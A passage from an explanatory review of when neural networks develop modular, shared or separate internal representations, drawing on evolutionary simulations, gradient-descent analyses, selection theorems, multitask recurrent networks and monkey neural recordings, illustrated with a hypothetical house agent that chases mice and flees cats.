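All three measures rose with structural modularity, but mostly at high values of $Q$. Two of them began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections run in each direction between the halves. The mask measure did not rise much until $Q$ was about 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, a network could have little or no specialisation. At that score, some 1,800 connections run each way to carry one bit, so each half can easily pass on far more about its digit than the other half needs.

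Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found similar results across several variations of the architecture. Specialisation appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had very limited resources. It also changed over time as information flowed between the modules, so a module that is specialised at one moment may not be at the next.

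### Evolving modular networks

Living things have organs and reuse protein parts for different purposes, but computer simulations of evolution mostly produce non-modular designs. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum review, discusses why. The simulations start with a population of random networks, score each one against a goal, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. According to the summary of results in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a constant goal usually leads to non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its score but make its modules less distinct.

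In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits under goals that kept changing but were built from the same subproblems. For example, a logic circuit with inputs $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ might first have to output 1 if $x$ differs from $y$ and $z$ differs from $w$, and then have to output 1 if $x$ differs from $y$ or $z$ differs from $w$. A circuit that is perfect for the first goal gives the wrong output for the second on 8 of the 16 possible inputs. If the circuit has a separate part for each comparison, changing how it combines their results corrects all eight errors. A circuit without this separation may need many simultaneous changes. After each switch, therefore, descendants of the modular circuit recover sooner and leave more copies.

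In the simulations, networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, kept those modules, and quickly rewired the connections between them whenever the goal changed. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes guide the population to a region where the best designs for the different goals lie close together, and that designs in this region tend to be modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later built a version simple enough to solve with equations, to explain why changing goals can also make evolution much faster (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

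Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, proposed a different cause. Biological connections take resources to build and maintain, and modular networks need fewer of them. If eight units that receive input from a picture all connect to eight units in the next layer, there are 64 connections. If the four units for the left half of the picture connect only to four of the units in the next layer, and the four for the right half connect only to the other four, there are 32. When the task does not require mixing the two halves at that stage, the other 32 connections use resources without helping with the task.

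To test this, Clune and colleagues evolved one set of networks for performance alone and another for both high performance and low connection cost. The second set was significantly more modular. It also adapted better to new goals, although the experiment did not select for adaptability. The adaptability that Kashtan and Alon's setup selects for can therefore arise as a by-product of reducing connection cost.

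Neither pressure always produces modularity. The gene-network simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated between targets, and modularity did not increase at any setting tested, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the alternation. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) complicates the argument that pressure to reduce wiring cost produces modularity. In its simulations of recurrent networks, selection settled on a level of modularity and then found the lowest-cost wiring compatible with it. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists several explanations that do not require modularity to be advantageous, including the accidental duplication of genes or whole subsystems.

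*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* makes a less famous proposal that is probably the closest match for an agent with sub-policies. In it, the goals do not change over time, but one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions and acquire new patterns without losing old ones. Modularity helps by keeping the patterns from interfering with each other. A trained agent is usually in a similar position. The house agent, for example, has to use the same weights to flee when a cat walks in and to chase a mouse a minute later.

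### Applying the same pressures with gradient descent

A pressure that produces modularity under evolution may not produce it under gradient descent. Evolution can delete a connection in a single mutation and compares whole networks with each other, while gradient descent makes small changes to all the weights of one network at once.

Changing goals are hard even to carry over. If examples of both goals appear in every batch of training data, the gradient averages over them and the network in effect has one constant goal, to do well on the mixture. If each goal lasts for a long phase, the network may simply overwrite what it learned in the phase before. (Multi-task networks do sometimes form clusters of units for related tasks.)

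Filan and colleagues tested the simpler idea that a task with separable parts leads to separable wiring. They gave networks two small images side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were independent, and the network had to add them and report the last digit of the sum, so it would benefit from processing the images separately before combining the results. Networks trained on the second version were easier to divide than their shuffled copies, by a wider margin than those trained on the first, but their raw n-cut was no better. The researchers trained each network by gradient descent on a single unchanging goal, which makes the result milder than Kashtan and Alon's but somewhat surprising, since a constant goal tended to destroy modules in the evolutionary simulations.

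Connection costs are easier to imitate. One way is to add a penalty in proportion to the size of every weight:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Filan and colleagues found that this penalty (with $\lambda = 0.00005$) lowered the n-cut of fully connected networks but made them less divisible relative to their shuffled copies. The penalty seems to have produced a few strong weights among many weak ones without arranging them into modules. Citing Clune and colleagues' work as motivation, they also tried pruning, which gradually removes weights until only a tenth are left. Pruning lowered the n-cut of fully connected networks, but it did not make trained small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, more divisible than their shuffled copies.

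Training can also reward divisibility directly. A penalty that Filan and colleagues designed for this purpose lowered the average n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing divisible wiring reduced accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs, with only a few groups handling each input, worked better in that study. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups' activity came to correlate with the class of the image.

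Together with Béna and Goodman's results, this suggests that wiring is a poor target for anyone who wants specialised parts. Ordinary training also probably puts little pressure on networks to develop sparse wiring. A standard chip usually takes as long to multiply by a weight of zero as by any other number, so removing an unnecessary connection from an artificial network saves almost no computing time.

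### What good performance requires of memory

Another approach, besides simulating a selection process, is to try to prove that any agent that does well enough at certain tasks must have certain internal features, regardless of how it acquired them. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, called for such "selection theorems" in 2021. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several, including one about modularity.

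The proofs turn prediction into betting. A history $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A test $T$ consists of a sequence of actions and an outcome that may follow them, and the agent bets for or against the outcome. In the house, two histories might end with the same view of an empty living room, though in one the cat went behind the sofa and in the other it left through the front door. The test could be walking over to the sofa and seeing a cat.

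Let the probability of the outcome be either $\tfrac{1}{2}+m$ or $\tfrac{1}{2}-m$, where $m$ is the test's margin. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}-m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible success rate, is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{2m}{\tfrac{1}{2}+m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

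For any test with a margin of at least $\gamma$, regret is therefore at least $w\,c(\gamma)$, where $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$.

If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, the agent must bet on seeing the cat with the same probability $q$ after each. It then makes the worse bet with probability $1-q$ when the cat is probably behind the sofa and $q$ when the cat has probably gone. These probabilities average one half, so the agent's average regret over the two histories is at least $c(\gamma)/2$. Nayebi calls a test that exposes this loss a witness. Its outcome has a probability of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma$ after the other.

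Corollary 3 applies this to tests that come in separate blocks, such as tests about cats and tests about mice. If block $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all tests and the agent's overall regret is $\bar\delta$, its regret within the block can be at most $\bar\delta/p_i$. It follows that

$$q_i \le \frac{2\,\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that, for a random pair of histories and a random test from block $i$, the agent's memory has merged the histories and the test is a witness to the difference.

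With $\gamma = 0.25$, $c(\gamma)$ is 2/3. For an agent with a regret of 0.01 and a block that makes up 20% of the tests,

$$q_i \le \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 2/3} = 0.15$$

If every draw from the block is a witness, the agent can have merged at most 15% of the distinctions. If only half the draws are witnesses, it can have merged up to 30% of those. For a block that makes up 2% of the tests, the bound is 1.5, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. An agent asked about cats in only one test out of fifty could forget every cat and still keep its regret down to 1%. At these settings, the bound is informative only for blocks that contain more than 3% of the tests, which limits its use for predicting how an agent will handle rare but important situations.

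The corollary requires memory to hold the distinctions, but not to store them in separate places. It constrains only whether two histories lead to the same memory state or to different ones. Suppose an agent must remember whether the cat is behind the sofa and whether the mouse is in the pantry. It could use one unit for each fact, or a single unit with four levels of activity, one for each combination of the two facts. Both designs distinguish all four situations, so both satisfy the corollary, but in the second an experimenter could not remove the memory of the cat and leave the memory of the mouse intact.

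The blocks also don't have to match anything inside the agent. The proof works for any division of the tests, including one that mixes questions about cats and mice at random, because it uses only each block's share of the total. In the paper's discussion, Nayebi lists modular specialisation among the features to expect in capable agents. Corollary 3 doesn't support this claim if "specialisation" means having parts with separate roles.

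Corollary 5 compares two agents. For each history, it lists the confident bets: for the outcome of a test if its probability is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma$, against it if the probability is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma$, and neither if it falls between. The corollary assumes that both agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, and that neither remembers any more than this list requires, so that two histories with the same list always lead to the same memory state. It also assumes that whenever two lists differ, the evaluation includes a witness to the difference. Then neither memory can be coarser than the list, because merging would cause regret, and neither can be finer. The two memories must match up to relabelling:

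$$M_1 = \varphi(M_2), \qquad M_2 = \psi(M_1)$$

This result offers limited help in reading many agents with the same tools, because the translations $\varphi$ and $\psi$ can be arbitrary lookup tables. The agent with two units and the agent with one four-level unit are translations of each other, yet a probe trained on the first agent's cat unit would be useless on the second. The assumption that agents remember nothing superfluous is also strong. An agent that remembers the colour of the cat violates it if no test depends on the colour.

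### Whether training finds what selection favours

In the 2022 exchange, someone who seems to be Turner criticized arguments of this kind. He replied to *Value Formation* that Ruthenis relied heavily on selection-level reasoning, which infers what a trained agent will be like from what would score well. Many designs would score well, but training reaches only those it can get to through small improvements from its starting point. Ruthenis answered that he had deliberately reasoned from local gradients, asking at each point which change would help the agent as it then was, rather than which finished design would be best regardless of the path to it.

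His argument for a pooled world-model partly bears him out. Suppose the house agent predicts the presence $m$ of a mouse as $\hat m$, without regard to cats, and consider a new connection of strength $v$ from the cat detector, whose activation is $c$. With a squared-error loss,

$$L(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - \hat m - v c)^2\big], \qquad \frac{dL}{dv}\bigg|_{v=0} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - \hat m)\,c\big]$$

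If mice are scarcer near cats than the agent predicts, the right-hand side is not zero, and even the first small step towards using the cat detector helps, so no foresight is needed.

This establishes one useful connection, which is much less than a unified world-model. The reply raised a similar point, the question of how an explicit world-model would differ from a network whose cat circuit is simply connected to an animal circuit. Ruthenis said the difference is whether a planner can access the information and use it flexibly, but he did not show that small steps lead there. A gradient of the right sign may also be outweighed by a larger one. The mouse circuit could reduce the same error by developing its own crude cat detector, and which of the two wins depends on the sizes of the gradients, which are very hard to judge from verbal arguments.

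Elsewhere in the same exchange, Ruthenis did reason from the end result. He argued that an agent which explicitly maximised reward would be an excellent design by the standards of the training procedure, because it could work out for itself whatever heuristics it needed. He added that he was not claiming training would select such an agent directly, and that no gradient leads to a direct representation of the reward. In his account, training gets close to it indirectly, through local steps, but he expects this to happen because the end result would perform well.

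In Csordás and colleagues' double-addition task, the two questions have different answers. One shared adder would need fewer weights and learn from twice as many examples, so any selection-level argument would favor it, but training produced two adders. Their explanation is that sharing requires the network to route both pairs of numbers to the same place and back again, which is hard to learn when the same weights must also do the adding. Once both adders give correct answers, the error is zero and no gradient remains to merge them. The same obstacle might keep two heuristics in the house agent separate if each had learned to work out whether a room is reachable.

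Nayebi's theorems avoid this objection because they apply to any agent with low enough regret, whether gradient descent, evolution or a programmer produced it. But they assume low regret on the relevant tests and don't show that training will produce an agent that achieves it.

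## When training shares a representation between tasks and when it separates them

The house agent can go through the pantry door to chase a mouse or to escape from a cat, so knowing whether the door is open is useful to both sub-policies. Its network might hold one representation of the door that both sub-policies read, or a separate one for each. Csordás and colleagues found that training produced two adders although one could have done the work. In other networks, training reliably produces a single shared part, and some fairly simple mathematics helps explain the difference.

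Two tasks share a representation if the same units encode the same information in the same way for both. Overlap is a weaker property that requires only that some units are active in both tasks. Suppose two units encode whether a door is open. During a chase, their activations are (1, 1) when the door is open and (−1, −1) when it is closed. During an escape, they are (1, −1) when it is open and (−1, 1) when it is closed. The tasks overlap completely because both units are equally active in each, but they don't share a representation of the door because the units encode the same information differently. A probe that adds the two activations therefore distinguishes an open door from a closed one during a chase, but always outputs zero during an escape.

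The usual test for sharing is therefore to train a probe on one task and apply it to another. If the probe still works, the network encodes the information along the same direction in both tasks, meaning the same pattern of relative activations across units. Several directions span a subspace, and two subspaces are orthogonal if a probe confined to one detects nothing from the other, as with the chase and escape codes. Removing units can't replace this test, because removing either unit in the example would damage both tasks, which an experimenter could easily mistake for evidence of sharing.

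### What one shared unit saves

Many training procedures use weight decay, a penalty on the square of every weight:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Take a network without nonlinear functions, in which $K$ outputs all need the same feature of the input with a weight of 1. In the house, the outputs might be five actions that all depend on whether the door is open. A hidden unit passes the feature on through an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$, so $ab = 1$. If every output has its own hidden unit, each unit costs

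$$a^2 + b^2 = (a-b)^2 + 2ab \ge 2$$

and the network pays at least $2K$. If all the outputs read one hidden unit, there is a single incoming weight $a$ and there are $K$ outgoing weights of $1/a$, which cost

$$C(a) = a^2 + \frac{K}{a^2}$$

This is lowest when $a^2 = \sqrt{K}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{K}$. For five outputs, the penalty is 10 with separate units and about 4.5 with a shared unit. For a hundred outputs, the penalties are 200 and 20.

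If the outputs need $K$ unrelated features, sharing saves nothing. One hidden unit cannot carry $K$ independent quantities, and the lowest possible cost is $2K$ however the network arranges them. Between these extremes, let two outputs each need a weighted combination of inputs, with both lists of weights having length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them being $\rho$. The lowest cost is then

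$$C(\rho) = 2\left(\sqrt{1+\rho} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\right)$$

With separate hidden units, the cost is 4 for every value of $\rho$. Pooling the units lowers the cost to 3.86 at $\rho = 0.5$, 3.39 at $\rho = 0.9$, and 2.83 when the two combinations are identical. Most of the reduction is therefore available only when the tasks need almost identical combinations.

So far this is selection-level reasoning of the kind that drew criticism in the 2022 exchange. In this case, though, small steps do lead to the shared design. Start with two outputs and two separate hidden units, with all four weights equal to 1, at a cost of 4. Add a connection of strength $\varepsilon$ from the first hidden unit to the second output, and weaken the second output's original connection to $1-\varepsilon$. The outputs don't change, and the cost becomes

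$$3 + \varepsilon^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^2 = 4 - 2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 3.82. Gradient descent finds this step because weight decay slightly shrinks the original connection, so the output falls a little short of its target. The resulting error then strengthens every connection that could make up the difference, including the new one.

The derivation ignores routing overhead, so it doesn't apply to the two adders, which have separate inputs. It applies best to sub-policies that use the same observation for different purposes.

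### The race between pathways

Training can also favor a shared pathway because it learns faster. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked this out for linear networks with gates, which are switches that open or close particular connections for each example. Their network has $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs. Each example uses one input group and one output group, so there are $M^2$ routes, all of which have to perform the same mapping. The house agent could have a small version of this problem, with four routes, if it could either see or hear a cat and had to respond by running or hiding.

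A weight learns only from examples in which its connection is open. The weights that carry sight learn when the agent sees the cat, but a hidden layer common to all four routes learns every time. Let $P$ be the number of routes that pass through a given hidden layer. If the network trains on all the routes, and its weights start small, the strength $u$ of the input and output weights and the strength $v$ of the hidden weights grow according to

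$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{\tau M^2}\, u v E$$

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{P}{\tau M^2}\, u^2 E$$

Here $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $E = S - D u^2 v$ is the remaining error. $S$ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the correct outputs, and $D$ measures how much the inputs vary. Each independent component of the mapping has its own pair of equations.

With $M = 10$, a hidden layer used by a single route has $P = 1$, and one used by every route has $P = 100$. From the same starting weights, the shared hidden layer initially learns 100 times faster than the dedicated one, and its input and output weights learn 10 times faster. In a network with both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error while the dedicated ones are still weak, leaving little error for the dedicated ones to learn from.

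The advantage depends on how many of the routes come up in training. In simulations with $M = 10$, training reliably produced a shared representation once about 40% of the routes were included. Saxe and colleagues found the same threshold with images of handwritten digits. They applied 100 transformations to the images and another 100 to the required answers, which gave 10,000 tasks. Accuracy was always high on the training tasks, and it became nearly perfect on the others once training included about 40% of the tasks. With a shared representation, an agent that has learned to run from a cat it sees, run from a cat it hears, and hide from a cat it sees should also hide from one it hears, even if it never trained on that combination.

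Large initial weights prevent a network from developing a shared representation. Its random features are already enough to solve the training tasks, so its hidden layers hardly change. It still reaches zero training error, but it fails on routes it hasn't seen. Two agents can therefore perform identically in training even if only one of them has learned a shared representation.

The race explains why sharing wins once a network can route its inputs, but it leaves open whether training will find the routing. Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, so their networks never have to learn which input goes to which output, and the need to learn this seems to have kept the two adders separate. They did find that an ordinary network learned a small logic problem, the exclusive-or of two inputs, in almost the same way as a gated one, but that problem involves far less routing.

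### What sharing costs

Suppose the house agent records an animal's position on a single scale, from −3 at the far left to +3 at the far right, and uses it for both chasing and fleeing. This works with one animal in the room. But if a cat is at −3 and a mouse is at +3, and both detectors add to the same scale, they sum to 0, and the agent behaves as if there were one animal straight ahead. Two separate scales would avoid the problem.

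*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), which draws on earlier work by Musslick and colleagues, describes a trade-off between shared and separate representations. Shared representations speed up learning and help it generalise, but limit how many tasks a network can carry out at once. Which is better depends on the environment, especially on how much an agent gains by doing two tasks at once rather than in sequence.

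Whether training produces shared or separate representations seems to depend on whether the network has to perform the tasks simultaneously. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) contrasts a network in which tasks share as much as possible with one in which every task has its own representation. Training on one task at a time generally leads to shared representations, because tasks that never run together cannot interfere with each other. If the network has to perform several tasks simultaneously, interference causes errors, and training separates the representations. Learning then takes longer, since the network has to learn each representation separately. Earlier evidence came from networks with one hidden layer and simple artificial tasks, but the paper reports results suggesting that the same holds for deep networks and harder tasks.

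Tasks can also interfere during training without ever running together. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the weights they share. A step of size $\eta$ that follows both changes the first task's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$$

Suppose two tasks share weights and have loss gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 1)$. A small gradient descent step on the summed loss, with learning rate $\eta$, raises the first loss by about $2\eta$ and lowers the second by about $7\eta$. The total loss falls, but the agent gets worse at the first task. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because larger rewards tend to produce larger gradients. If the reward for catching a mouse is ten times the reward for avoiding a cat, the mouse task can dominate the updates to the shared weights.

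Training on the mixture stops when the two gradients cancel, $g_1 = -g_2$. If neither is zero at that point, changing the shared weights to reduce one task's error would increase the other's. Units that serve only one task can still reduce that task's error without affecting the other. A network with spare units could therefore begin with a shared code and later add separate corrections for each task.

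### Networks that learn many tasks

If the arguments so far are right, tasks with the same requirements should share representations, and tasks that conflict should have separate ones. Neuroscientists have tested a similar idea by training recurrent networks on sets of tasks that laboratory animals perform. In early experiments, a single network learned 20 tasks, and its units formed groups. Silencing one group impaired only the tasks that shared a particular computation. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) set out to explain why in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*.

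The networks learned up to 15 tasks. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle, must remember it through a delay, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate rule input indicates the current task. Every unit could connect to every other, and training did not reward modularity.

Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay as they are while the input is constant. A network can use fixed points as memory if nearby activity settles into them. To remember a direction, for example, it can use a ring of fixed points with one position on the ring for each direction. The question was whether MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring or one each. They blended the two rule inputs,

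$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{Anti}} + \alpha\, u_{\text{Pro}}$$

and found the fixed points again at each of 20 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If the points move smoothly from one task's positions to the other's, the same structure serves both tasks. A sudden jump suggests two structures.

While the direction was displayed, the two tasks drove the network's activity to different fixed points, and the network reversed the direction for one task but not the other. After that, the network stored the required response for both tasks as a position on the same ring.

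The networks that learned all 15 tasks followed the same pattern. Two tasks that required the network to remember which of two categories a direction belonged to used the same pair of fixed points, and tasks that required an exact direction used a ring. DelayAnti calls for a delayed response in the opposite direction, and ReactPro calls for an immediate response in the same direction. But these two tasks shared almost no activity while the direction was shown, and their fixed points jumped when the inputs were blended. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because another way of blending the inputs might have connected the points. Still, the comparison shows that tasks don't share structure merely because they are in the same network.

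The groups of units corresponded to these computations. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced the group for delayed responses, the network got worse at tasks with a delayed response and at no others. The network was therefore modular, with modules for remembering, reversing and responding, but each module was shared by several tasks. Someone looking for one module per task would have found none for most of the tasks, and could have wrongly concluded that the network was not modular. Sub-policies could be similar. The house agent might have a distinct part for locating animals and another for choosing a path, but none specifically for chasing mice.

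Shared parts also made new tasks easy to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on the other 14 tasks, froze all the weights, and then taught them MemoryAnti by training only the connections from a new rule input. Pretraining on two tasks worked about as well, as long as one involved reversing a direction and the other remembering one. Without a reversal task in pretraining, learning was much slower or failed. Because the original weights were frozen, the new input must have recruited existing computations, or at least put existing dynamics to a new use.

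*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar result for decisions about value. In 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice, four kinds used largely overlapping subspaces. A choice among three options needed one more dimension than a choice between two. The fifth kind, which presented the options one after the other and so required the network to hold the first in memory, used a nearly orthogonal subspace.

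Researchers built all of these tasks from common elements, which makes sharing more likely than it would be for an arbitrary set. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* partly addresses this concern. It reports that training on several tasks produces abstract codes, in which a variable is encoded in much the same way whatever the values of the others. These codes appeared even when only a fraction of the tasks were closely related to the underlying variables, and also under reinforcement learning.

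The form of the input matters too. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) studied behaviour that depends on context, as when the same stimulus calls for different responses under different rules. Specialised groups of units emerged only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied along a few independent directions. This is probably because a high-dimensional input already contains many mixtures of stimulus and context, so a network can read the right response from them without building a separate group for each context. They also found a kind of module that a search for dedicated groups of units would miss, in which contexts use orthogonal subspaces of the same units. The chase and escape codes at the start of this section had that form.

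### Shared codes in monkeys

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for shared codes in two monkeys. The monkeys saw an object whose colour ranged between red and green and whose shape ranged between two prototypes, and they reported a category by looking at one of four targets. There were three tasks:

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
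|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 thus combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. The task changed once a monkey performed well enough. No cue identified the new task, so the monkeys had to infer it from their rewards.

The researchers recorded from 1,081 neurons in five brain regions and applied the test for sharing described earlier. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode colour during C2 could also decode it during C1, and vice versa. The two tasks required different eye movements, so the classifier could not have been detecting just the planned movement. A classifier for eye movements transferred between S1 and C1 in the same way.

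The colour classifiers carried over between tasks less well, and with a delay, in the frontal eye fields, the parietal cortex and the inferior temporal cortex than in the prefrontal cortex. In the striatum they did not carry over at all, even though activity there contained information about colour. The code for eye movements was shared in all five regions. Some of the variation could come from the number of neurons recorded, which was 480 in the prefrontal cortex and only 64 in the parietal cortex. But the striatum result, at least, suggests that one brain can hold both shared and task-specific codes for the same fact.

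The prefrontal cortex seemed to limit interference between tasks by strengthening the information that the current task required and weakening the rest. Tafazoli and colleagues point out that one might instead have expected the monkeys' months of practice to produce separate codes that don't interfere. In one set of trials, the monkeys began the colour task, C1, when their last task with the same eye movements had been S1, so at first they tended to judge shape. Between the 40th trial and the 110th, the accuracy of the shared colour classifier rose from 64% to 69%, while classifier accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. These changes are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if the monkeys were gradually switching from judging shape to judging colour.

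The researchers suggest that the codes stayed shared because the monkeys had to keep learning which task was in force. A simpler possible explanation is that the monkeys never had to do two tasks at once, a demand that pushes artificial networks to separate their codes.

The experiment did not alter the neurons' activity, so it doesn't establish that the monkeys relied on the shared codes, though there is some indirect evidence that they did. On individual trials of C1, the strength of the shared colour code predicted the strength of the shared movement code a moment later. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, a study of memory for tones, performance was better when the codes for different stages of the task overlapped more in the medial prefrontal cortex, but not in the posterior parietal cortex. The shared code did not appear when the task was passive.

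### Capacity, regularisation and the order of training

Networks can share codes between tasks even when they have enough units to keep them separate. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times larger on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, without the random noise they normally added, and were surprised to find that the networks still shared their fixed points. A shortage of units therefore can't be the main cause of sharing. Weight decay might be, since it penalizes duplicate codes even when there is room for them, and most of the networks in the study were trained with penalties on squared weights and activity. The learning-speed advantage of sharing doesn't depend on a shortage either, so it takes more than spare capacity to make separate codes worthwhile.

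Whether separate codes end up in separate units depends partly on the type of unit. Say that a network has to represent whether a cat is present ($s_1$) and whether a mouse is present ($s_2$), each being 0 or 1. It could use one unit for each fact, or it could use two mixtures:

$$h_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The squared activations add up to $s_1^2 + s_2^2$ in both designs, and the squared weights are also equal, so ordinary penalties are the same for both. But many networks use units that cannot go below zero, and $h_2$ is negative when there is a mouse and no cat, so the second unit needs a constant $1/\sqrt{2}$ added to it. If all four combinations of cat and mouse are equally common, this raises the average squared activity from 1 to 1.5, and a penalty on activity is then lower for separate units. If mice only appear together with cats,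 $h_2$ is never negative, so the mixture needs no constant and incurs no extra penalty.

This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that networks whose units could not go negative had groups of specialised units. They found similar groups of computations in networks whose units ranged from −1 to 1, but these did not line up with individual units. Non-negativity is probably not the whole explanation, because in the 20-task experiments, units that could not go negative but levelled off at a maximum also tended to form very few groups. The type of unit affected the number of groups far more than the strength of the penalties did.

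The order of training also affects how many units tasks share. Most of the 20-task networks trained on all their tasks in random alternation. Other networks learned a series of tasks one after another, using a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks. In these networks, two similar decision tasks shared many more units. Most of the useful weights are already fixed when a new task begins, so the network has to reuse them. An agent that learns its sub-policies in stages may therefore have more mixed units than one that learns them together, even if the two behave alike.

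These results predict that the house agent will share some representations between sub-policies and separate others. It should have one representation of the pantry door, because every sub-policy needs the same fact about it and the door is in only one state at a time. The positions of the cat and the mouse should share a code if the two animals are never in view together, but have separate codes if the agent often has to chase one while avoiding the other. Separate codes are more likely to use dedicated units, which an experimenter could find one by one, if the units' activations cannot be negative, training penalises activity, and cats and mice come and go independently. Otherwise the two positions may be represented as different directions in the same units. If training began with large weights, or covered only a few combinations of situation and response, the sub-policies might not share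 even a representation of the door.

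## Common formats for information passed between parts of a network

The house agent can share one representation of the pantry door without encoding anything else in a uniform way. It might also record how far away the cat, the mouse and the cupboard are. If it uses a common format for distance, a probe trained on the distance to the cat will also read the distance to the mouse. Otherwise, an observer needs a separate probe for every object. Ruthenis expects common formats wherever the parts of a network have to communicate, and his argument has several steps that can fail separately.

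### From exchanging information to sharing a code

In his follow-up essay on internal interfaces, Ruthenis imagines a customer who has materials and wants a sculpture, and an artist who can make sculptures but has no materials. The customer's message has to pick out one sculpture from all those the artist could make. If there are only a few, the two can number them. Otherwise, the customer can describe the sculpture piece by piece, giving the number of figures and each figure's height and facial expression. Either way, a symbol has to mean the same thing each time the customer places an order. Ruthenis expects the same consistency in messages between two parts of a network when neither can do the whole job. In the house agent, the world-model holds the mouse's position but can't choose a route, and the search can choose a route but needs the position.

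The argument's first assumption is that parts have to exchange information. Sometimes they don't, because a part can compute what it needs itself, as in the network that learned two separate adders. The assumption is more likely to hold when the information takes a lot of computation to produce and many parts use it, which is also when weight decay favours a shared representation.

The next assumption is that messages keep a stable meaning. A network's weights stay fixed while it runs, so a receiving part responds to the same pattern in the same way unless some other input changes the response. For example, a receiver with access to the current task could use both of the last section's codes for the door, one during a chase and the other during an escape. A stable code is therefore simpler for the receiver but not necessary.

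A commenter under the essay supplied a further step. If two parts already communicate, a third will probably find it easier to learn their code than to invent a new one and teach it to them. A small calculation shows when this is right. Suppose the receiving part weights two incoming activations by $r = (1, 0)$, because its existing senders use the first unit. A new part has to send it a number $s$, and does so by writing $s\,w$, where $w = (0, 0.1)$. The receiver gets $s\,(r \cdot w)$, which is zero at first. If it needs to get $s$ itself, and $s^2$ averages 1, then

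$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r \cdot w)^2, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = (1 - r \cdot w)\, r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = (1 - r \cdot w)\, w$$

Each set of weights moves in the direction of the other, at a speed proportional to the other's size, so the new part's weights $w$ start out changing ten times as fast as the receiver's weights $r$. By the time the error reaches zero, $w$ has turned 81 degrees towards the existing code, while $r$ has turned less than 4. The existing senders would reduce even that small change, because it distorts their messages.

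But the result depends on the new part starting with small weights. If $w$ had started at $(0, 1)$, both sets of weights would have turned 22.5 degrees and stopped 45 degrees apart. The message would get through, but in a compromise code that distorts the older senders' output. Large initial weights therefore make common formats less likely, as they do shared representations.

The argument that codes become consistent applies only to senders that share a receiver. Four senders with separate connections to each of three receivers could use twelve different codes. Ruthenis accordingly expects consistency on the channel where heuristics post their activation strengths, because a single mechanism has to compare them all. He doesn't expect it where heuristics take in information from the world-model, since each can learn to do that in its own way.

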